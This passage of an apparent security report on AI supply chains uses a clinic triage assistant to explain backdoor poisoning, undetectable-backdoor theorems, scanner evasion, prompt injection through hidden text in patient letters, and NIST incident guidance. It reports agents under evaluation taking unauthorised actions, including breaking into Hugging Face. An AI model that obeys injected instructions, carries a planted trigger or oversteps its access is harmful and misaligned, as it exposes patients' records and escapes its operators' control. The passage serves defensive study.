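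The specification became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025 with the same title and almost the same wording on scope. The technical specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, including a Google guide, an Nvidia software tool and a trial version of OpenAI's safety framework. A firm claiming conformity would have struggled to say what conforming to all of these meant. The European Standard mentions the same documents only as useful background, so a firm can apply the standard without them.

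ETSI's publicity and a news report suggest a wider audience than the UK code has, but they don't establish that a hub or a pure reseller has any duties. ETSI named vendors among those the technical specification serves, and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* includes them among the users of the European Standard. However, "vendor" usually means a firm that sells what it makes, and such firms were never excluded.

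The main change is the document's formal standing. National standards organisations voted to approve the European Standard, according to ETSI. They then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's followed early in 2026.

National adoption does not make the standard compulsory for firms. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. The entry gives providers of high-risk systems no basis for being presumed to comply with the AI Act if they follow the standard, although it may still help them organise their work.

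There is much less evidence that firms follow either document. A study for DSIT found that a significant number of companies in the UK market sell security services that correspond to parts of the code. A firm that wants help can probably buy it, but the study doesn't measure how many firms have bought it. In its 2024 consultation paper, DSIT said it intended to monitor uptake of the code and would keep considering whether regulation was necessary.

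## What testing a finished model can and cannot show

The UK code requires developers to test every model before release, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep testing their products afterwards. Testers usually send a model many inputs and check its answers. This works well for faults that show up often, but poorly for fault 3, the backdoor that poisoned training data left in the base model, because the clinic's assistant misbehaves only when a message contains the trigger.

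### The odds of hitting a rare trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in one message in a billion, and the vendor tests the assistant on a million messages chosen at random. If p is the chance that a single message contains the trigger, then all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ n × p = 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The shortcut n × p works only while the result is small. The full formula gives these chances for larger tests:

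| Random tests | Chance of hitting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

A clinic that receives 200 messages a day would need about 41,000 years to collect three billion messages. An attacker could also pick a much rarer trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and most of them never appear in anyone's messages.

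If the assistant completes a million tests without a failure, the vendor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million messages of the kind tested. That is reassuring about accidental faults, which patients set off at random, but not about a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears and could make the assistant fail on every message they send.

Even a test that happened to trigger the backdoor might not expose it. The tester would see one urgent message ranked as routine and could easily mistake this for an ordinary error.

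### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Testers can search for inputs that make a model behave oddly, rather than choosing inputs at random, or they can study its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can defeat even these methods in some cases. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

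The definition of "undetectable" compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a model h, and a dishonest one produces a model h′ together with the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester D that answers 1 for "suspicious" and 0 for "clean", the difference

| Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

is negligible. In other words, the tester raises the alarm about equally often for both models. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor, just as it could break most encryption.

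How much the proof covers depends on what the tester can see. A tester with query access can send inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. Almost no input carries a valid signature by chance, but anyone with the secret key can make one, and the component then overrides the model's answer. No efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

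A tester with full access also has the weights and might notice the component that checks signatures, so the proof for this case is narrower. It covers two kinds of simple network, each with a single layer of randomly chosen features between input and output. For one kind, the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even with the weights and the training data, a tester cannot distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering without solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base encryption on, even against quantum computers. For the other kind, the proof assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

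The theorem shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but not that any real model contains such a backdoor. The paper calls its full-access result a proof of concept. Developers of language models adjust billions of weights over many rounds of training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting numbers would survive that process.

Fault 3 also involves a different attacker. The base developer is honest, and the attacker controls only some of the training text. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical defences already exist.

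*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who work only through the labels on training examples. Such an attacker teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers by supplying examples that follow the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that also recognises the triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. The result is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't show that a defender can detect a backdoor. Reconstruction also requires examples, which Kaneko expects to come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigations after an incident. The clinic's vendor would have none before an incident.

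The theorem is a stronger argument for examining the supply chain when the trainer itself might be dishonest. A customer could then ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, including proof of where the random numbers came from. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The proof also wouldn't expose fault 3, because the base developer ran its procedure correctly, but on bad data.

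### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much bad data an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), using about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

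The planted behaviour was harmless. After a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, which the researchers could measure without training the model further. They used perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison.

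Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

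The main experiment compared only three quantities, so the threshold for that behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. It considers getting the text into a developer's dataset a bigger obstacle than writing enough of it.

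The study also left out the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. When Souly and colleagues kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. A vendor might therefore hope that its own fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in such requests, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string.

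This took about 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1% of the training text, which is much more than the 2025 study used. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but one planted with little poison may survive only weakly.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when requests did not contain the trigger.

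### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A vendor that can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One of their examples is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out. The inputs to each addition now look random, so whoever planted the errors can't aim them at this particular x and y. The chance that at least one of the three additions is wrong is at most about 45%. By repeating the procedure with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer, the user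 can make an error very unlikely.

The method depends on addition, which lets the user break one question into several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. They make assumptions about the task, not the model, so the methods work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. But the urgency of a patient's letter is unlikely to follow any such formula. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

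The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors describes another remedy, adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change.

### Scanners for open-weight models

The clinic's vendor has the base model's weights, so it can do more than ask questions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing in advance what the trigger or the bad behaviour might be. It relies on three regularities:

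- Backdoored models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them and can be made to repeat parts of it. The technical paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that whole poisoned examples often leak out, trigger included.
- When a trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the surrounding text, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
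- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner draws memorised text out of the model, scores suspicious fragments and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters on a public hub, where presumably nearly all the models are clean.

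Microsoft warns that the method works best when a trigger produces one fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. Other researchers have since found cases that are harder for scanners of this kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsessive interest in a fictional series, rather than a phrase. The method relies on the trigger appearing in text the model generates freely, but only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a released scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning biased a whole task without a trigger. The text it drew from all 18 did contain traces of the biased content, so a person reading it might have noticed something.

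An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also train a model to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method that looks for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For two backdoors trained against the method's score, it recovered no part of either trigger, and both backdoors still worked every time. The weights still contained evidence of the triggers, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover them, but the attacker could then train against that too.

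Detection is more advanced for some image models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a scanner that reached an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models that locate objects in pictures, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. Most backdoors in such models respond to a visible patch in the picture, so the scanner has something fairly definite to look for, whereas a trigger in text could be a phrase, a topic or a style of writing.

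*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a common set of attacks, including one designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, in which the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to learn what triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A developer needs this detail to repair its own model, but a vendor choosing between base models may not, since credible evidence of a backdoor is reason enough to choose another model.

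### Poison in honestly listed data

Because testing has limits, it makes sense to ask where a model's data came from, but the answer may not reveal poisoned data. Suppose the base developer lists every website it used and publishes a hash of the dataset in its AIBOM. If an attacker had planted text on one of those sites before the developer copied it, the list would still be accurate and the hash would still match the poisoned dataset.

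Provenance helps a developer decide what to leave out of the training data. The developer can prefer sources that few outsiders can edit, or give anonymous web pages less weight. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the origin of training text as part of an agent's security, although they doubt that filtering alone will be enough. Their poisoned text could read like ordinary prose, with no odd strings for a filter to detect, and they argue that filters would have to catch nearly all of it.

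The 2025 results suggest how hard that is. If an attacker planted 250 documents, a filter that removed 60% of them would leave 100, the number with which the attack failed in those experiments. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96% to leave the same 100. The safe number may differ for other behaviours and larger models, and nobody running a filter knows how many poisoned documents there were at the start.

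### The backdoor in the base model

The vendor's ordinary product tests, a comparison of benchmark scores, or a rerun of the base developer's own evaluations would almost certainly have missed the phrase that triggers fault 3.

Scanning the weights would have given the vendor a better chance of finding the backdoor, because scanners most easily find backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed result. It is hard to estimate how much better, because Microsoft tested its scanner on backdoors it had added to existing models. This one came from a few documents among the billions of words in the original training data, and the base model may have memorised those documents less clearly. The vendor should scan the model both before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may make the backdoor harder to detect without removing it. If the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers and doesn't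 share the weights, the clinic can't scan them.

Component records would not have revealed the poison at the time of purchase, because nobody tampered with the model file after its release. If somebody discovered the poison later, the clinic could check the AIBOM, see that its assistant derives from the affected model, and ask the vendor to replace it.

Checks on the training data, such as those in task PW.3.1 of NIST's AI profile, could have stopped the fault before it reached anyone else, but only the base developer could have made them. The vendor could check its own medical letters carefully and still find nothing wrong, because the poison was in a dataset it had never seen.

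## Security in operation and during training

Even if the clinic's vendor has a clean build machine, the right base model and no poisoned data, the letter in fault 4 could still work, because the triage assistant has to read whatever patients send. The harm depends on which records the assistant can open, where it can send text and whether anyone checks its replies. NIST's AI profile excludes deployment and operation, so the clinic needs other guidance on these points. Much of what NIST is writing on them is still in draft.

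### Why a model follows instructions in a letter

When a message arrives, the vendor's program assembles a prompt, the text it feeds to the model. The prompt might begin with the vendor's instructions to rank the message and draft a reply, continue with the patient's history and end with the uploaded letter. The model processes all this as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. If the letter contains an instruction to copy another patient's record into the reply, nothing in the sequence reliably separates it from the vendor's instructions.

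Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a website has a box for a surname and pastes whatever a visitor types into a command that looks up that name. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up, even if it is SQL.

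Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model processes both as tokens, so the vendor has no separate place to put untrusted text. David C writes that researchers are instead trying to detect attacks, train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and mark which parts of a prompt are data. These methods can make an attack harder, but they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

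David C argues from how current models work and reports no measurements of how well the defences perform. A model with separate channels for instructions and data would weaken his case. Until someone builds one that works, a vendor should plan for some attacks to succeed.

Even a good defence may not hold against a persistent attacker. If a filter stops 99% of malicious letters, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, then at least one of 100 letters gets through with probability

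1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and improve the next letter, and a clinic that notices the failures can block the sender. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

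By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better tools and habits. He fears a similar wave of breaches as firms add generative AI to most of their software. The recovery could be harder this time because developers of AI systems have no complete fix like the one web developers could adopt.

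### Limiting what the assistant can do

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The assistant can open patient records and the letter's author cannot, so the author gets the assistant to open them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The vendor should therefore assume that an attacker can make the assistant do anything its connections allow, and should restrict those connections with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement.

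He recommends that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the assistant, this again means access only to the record of the patient who wrote.

The rule can deprive the assistant of useful information. If a patient's sister uploads a letter on his behalf, she may have no right to see his record, so the assistant should not open the record while reading her letter. The vendor then has to accept a less informed ranking, or make an exception and add another safeguard, such as never letting the assistant reply to anyone except the patient.

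Restricting access to records does not protect the ranking. A hidden instruction could tell the assistant to rank the letter as urgent, which would move its sender ahead of sicker patients. The assistant has to be able to rank messages, so the vendor can't remove that permission. A rule that always marks certain symptoms as urgent would stop a letter from pushing a serious case down the list, but it would not stop false claims of urgency, so the clinic also needs staff to look at the messages. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

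### Changes after release

A clinic might at first use the assistant only to rank messages, then a year later let it send routine replies without a human check and give it access to the appointment calendar. The weights are the same, and the vendor's tests of the model may still be accurate, but a letter that could once only have affected the ranking can now cause the assistant to send information out of the clinic.

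The assistant may also become easier to fool when the vendor retrains the model or rewords its instructions. If the assistant relies on another company's hosted model, that company may replace the model on its own schedule. Somebody should repeat the prompt-injection tests after each change, so they need to know when one happens. The clinic's contract could require the vendor to announce changes to the model, and the clinic to announce new connections and permissions.

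Monitoring could catch problems between tests, but there are few established practices to follow. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent. The clinic's existing security tools may not help much. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop in May 2026 at which participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. Such monitoring could miss Fault 4 because an authorised program opens a record it has permission to open and sends a reply, as it does in normal use.

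### Who can stop the letter

The vendor and the clinic control different parts of the defence against fault 4.

| Remedy | The vendor's part | The clinic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Write code that opens only the sender's record | Give the assistant's account no wider rights than it needs |
| Make the attack harder | Remove invisible text and mark letters as data | None, beyond asking what the vendor has done |
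| Check replies | Block replies that contain another patient's details | Have staff read replies before they go out |
| Keep logs | Record inputs, outputs and attempts to open records | Follow up suspicious activity |
| Deal with the remaining risk | Explain it to the clinic | Decide whether to accept it, and plan to work without the assistant |

Limiting access is the best place to start, because it still works when the model follows an attacker's instruction. Both firms should do it, so that a mistake in the vendor's code doesn't expose every record the clinic holds. Removing invisible text is worth doing and would stop the instruction in white type on a white page, but an attacker could put the same instruction in small print at the bottom of the letter.

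David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every use of a connected tool. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of refused requests for other patients' records may give early warning. The logs will contain medical details, so they need protection as well.

If the vendor hosts the assistant, it also holds those logs. The clinic still has an independent source, its own records system, which can show that the assistant opened one patient's file while handling another patient's letter. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes the general point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He advises customers to rely on logs made by the systems that an AI agent acts on, and to treat the agent's own account as a claim to check. (An agent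 is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening files or sending messages.)

The clinic can do all of its tasks without understanding the model. It can restrict an account, have a receptionist read replies and keep a paper procedure for days when the assistant is off. The UK code assigns some of these duties to the operator, but few American documents divide the work this way.

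### NIST's drafts for organisations that use AI

An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term doesn't imply a more capable system, since NIST also applies it to programs that only make predictions. NIST has renamed its projects but left earlier publications unchanged, so it's best to search for its guidance under both names.

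The document closest to the clinic's needs is a preliminary draft known as the Cyber AI Profile, or IR 8596. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to organisations that are adopting AI or facing attackers who use it. The framework describes outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For AI, the draft adds priorities and considerations to those outcomes in three focus areas:

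- "Secure" is about the security problems of bringing AI into an organisation's systems.
- "Defend" is about using AI to improve the organisation's own defences.
- "Thwart" is about withstanding attacks that others carry out with AI.

Only the first concerns the security of the triage assistant. The other two could matter to the clinic for different reasons, for instance if criminals used AI to write convincing emails to its staff. Megas and colleagues present all three side by side and ask reviewers whether separate versions would be more useful. They probably would be for a small organisation with one AI product.

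NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May 2026, on the profile's elements, technical content and usability. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST intended the preliminary draft to lead to an initial public draft, so the text could change a good deal before organisations have a final version to cite in contracts.

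NIST's control overlays are meant to be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security controls, such as rules for user accounts and logging, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five:

1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model;
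2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
3. using a single AI agent;
4. using several agents together;
5. security controls for AI developers.

The first overlay would suit the clinic, and the third might too, if the assistant acts without waiting for staff. The fifth is for developers, so the vendor could use it alongside NIST's AI profile, which the overlays will draw on. The series would therefore cover both development and operation, with separate advice for each.

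So far there is little to apply. NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and followed it in January 2026 with *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of a general introduction and the overlay for predictive AI. It asked for comments by 13 February to consider for the first public draft, but in early December 2026 the project page still listed no public draft of any overlay. The outline covers predictive AI, whereas the clinic's assistant uses a language model to read letters and write replies.

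On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a separate index of attacks on agents. The clinic and vendor could use its terms in their contract to specify which attacks the vendor must test for. The comment period runs until 18 December, so the terms may still change.

### When testing affects outsiders

Developers now also test AI agents by giving them tools and long tasks, and an agent with a working internet connection can act on other people's systems before its release. The division between development and operation is based on the assumption that a model affects outsiders only after release, which was reasonable when tests consisted of questions and answers.

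In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used public model hub. The Mitiga executive writes that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party. His list includes 15 systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI. His company sells security services, and his count depends on what the developers chose to disclose, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen.

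The affected organisations had not bought a product that then caused these problems. Hugging Face, for example, was not deploying the agents that broke into it. Guidance limited to released products would not have covered the event, and supply-chain guidance would have covered it only for the hub's users, who might worry about the files they had downloaded. The evaluation was part of the development process, where the SSDF's practices mostly aim to keep intruders out of the developer's systems. Developers now also have to protect outsiders from activity that starts inside those systems.

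### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices. The list is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. The clinic's vendor, which fine-tunes a model to sort messages, is probably not part of the main audience.

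The practices fall into five phases:

| Phase | What the practices cover |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and the readiness of staff and the organisation |
| Detect | Watching for unexpected activity, and protecting the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collecting evidence, and stopping unwanted activity |
| Recover | Checking containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Working with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public |

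The agencies based the list on existing security guidance, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide, SP 800-61. Their main new term is "SI control incident", which occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agents' task or keep them under human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

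NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, and it fits the definition of a control incident for OpenAI if the agents had no instruction to attack Hugging Face. Some control incidents, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment, do not involve computer security.

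The word "uninstructed" excludes two of the clinic's four faults. According to a footnote, the agencies regard an agent's action as instructed by the attacker if it results from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately planted in the agent's model. A letter that makes the assistant disclose a record therefore counts as an ordinary attack, and so does the phrase that triggers the backdoor in fault 3. The distinction may be hard to apply at first, because staff who find that an agent has opened the wrong files may not know for days whether a hidden instruction was responsible. They have to stop the agent either way.

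The NSA (2026) blurs the boundary in its press release by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An agent obeying a malicious letter would fit that description. The NSA also strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, a much larger group than the document's main audience. A clinic that read only the press release could conclude that the guidance was written for its situation.

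"Significant" is also undefined in practice. The agencies expect organisations to set their own criteria for severity and list a common scoring method as future work. Two developers could therefore class the same event differently, one as a reportable incident and the other as a minor fault.

The practices' voluntary status may matter less over time. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a firm designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Courts had not yet had much chance to test these predictions.

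In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive objects that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected their victims. He overstates this, since the document mentions deployers and includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties. But an outside firm still has to rely on the developer to notice a problem and tell the firm about it. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there. That delay is weak evidence of whether the practices work, because it came before or around the time they appeared. Still, a firm that relies on the developer for notice would also want its own logs and its own way to block an agent.

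NIST plans to fill some of the remaining gaps by revising SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Fault 4 would fit naturally in the first part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November on the May workshop's findings, also lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. Workshop participants wanted contracts to settle some of these responsibilities in advance, with stronger provisions on what vendors are responsible for and when they must report an incident.

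## Who answers for a model that someone else made

A contract can divide responsibilities between the clinic and its vendor, but it doesn't bind the developer of the base model. That developer knows how it collected its training data, the vendor knows what the assistant is for, and the clinic controls the accounts and patient records. A security fault can depend on all three organizations, so a law or contract has to settle which one must prevent it and which must answer for it.

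### How far each firm can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a firm can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The clinic knows its vendor and may know who developed the base model. In fault 3, the source of the poisoned text is at least one step beyond that developer.

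Even when firms know each other, a model's maker can't foresee every use, and its customers usually can't examine the model or find out how the maker trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single firm knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. They base this on how AI services and contracts work, not on a survey of firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the evidence on who supplies whom as still underdeveloped in 2026.

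According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), warnings may fail to reach the user because suppliers keep information confidential, because they don't know they have created a risk, or because the risk appears only when somebody combines their components. The base developer in fault 3 can't warn anyone about poison it hasn't noticed. In fault 4, the danger comes from combining a model that follows written instructions with an account that can open patient records.

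### The whole duty on the final seller

One solution is to make the final seller responsible for everything in the product. The customer then deals with only one firm, which chose the components and earns money from them. Sheh and Geappen observe that end-users tend to be the most exposed to risk and liability although they are the least informed, which is a reason not to make them trace a fault through the supply chain.

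The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) largely takes this approach. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council also refer to a separate directive on defective products, which imposes strict liability: manufacturers are liable for damage from unsafe products even if they were not at fault. A reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that people have already argued for strict liability for algorithmic systems because blame is hard to assign among many contributors.

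This solution works well for faults 1 and 2, because the vendor controls its build machine and can check the model file it downloads. For fault 3, it gives the clinic someone to claim against, but it doesn't help the vendor find the phrase that triggers the backdoor. It also doesn't make the base developer more careful with its data, unless the vendor can recover the cost from that developer or threaten to use another model. A small vendor might also go bankrupt before compensating everyone.

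Cobbe and colleagues also object that a firm with a duty it can't perform has an incentive to pretend it has complied, while the firm that controls the training has no obligations. They were criticising the proposed AI Act, which legislators later changed, but the objection applies to any law that makes the seller alone responsible for how others trained a model.

### A separate duty for each firm

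Another solution is to make each firm responsible for its own part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The UK code's roles are a simpler version of this. Under this rule, the base model's developer would have to check its own training data for poisoning.

But a system can be insecure even if every part meets its own requirements. Cobbe and colleagues point out that developers may have evaluated the components against different threats, and that guarantees for separate components may not hold for the combination. In fault 4, the base developer could say that its model follows instructions as customers expect. The vendor could say that its program used an authorised account, and the clinic could say that it granted the access the vendor requested. Somebody therefore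 also needs a duty that covers the combination, and the obvious candidate is the firm that builds the system.

The clinic would also have to work out which firm's part had failed before it could make a claim. Most of the evidence, such as training records and build logs, would belong to the firms it was accusing.

### The division left to contract

The firms could instead divide the duties by contract, as NIST's AI profile suggests. They know their own system better than a legislator does and can agree on details such as who reads the logs. This could work between the clinic and a vendor that wants its business.

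It works less well between the vendor and a large AI company. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer smaller customers standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them. The provider has many customers and can do without any one of them, but the vendor may have built its whole product around the provider's model. Changing supplier may not help much, since Cobbe and colleagues saw supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

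Lawmakers can combine the three solutions by making the seller answer for the whole system, requiring suppliers to give the seller the information it needs, and leaving the details to contract. The EU's AI Act does roughly this for high-risk systems.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

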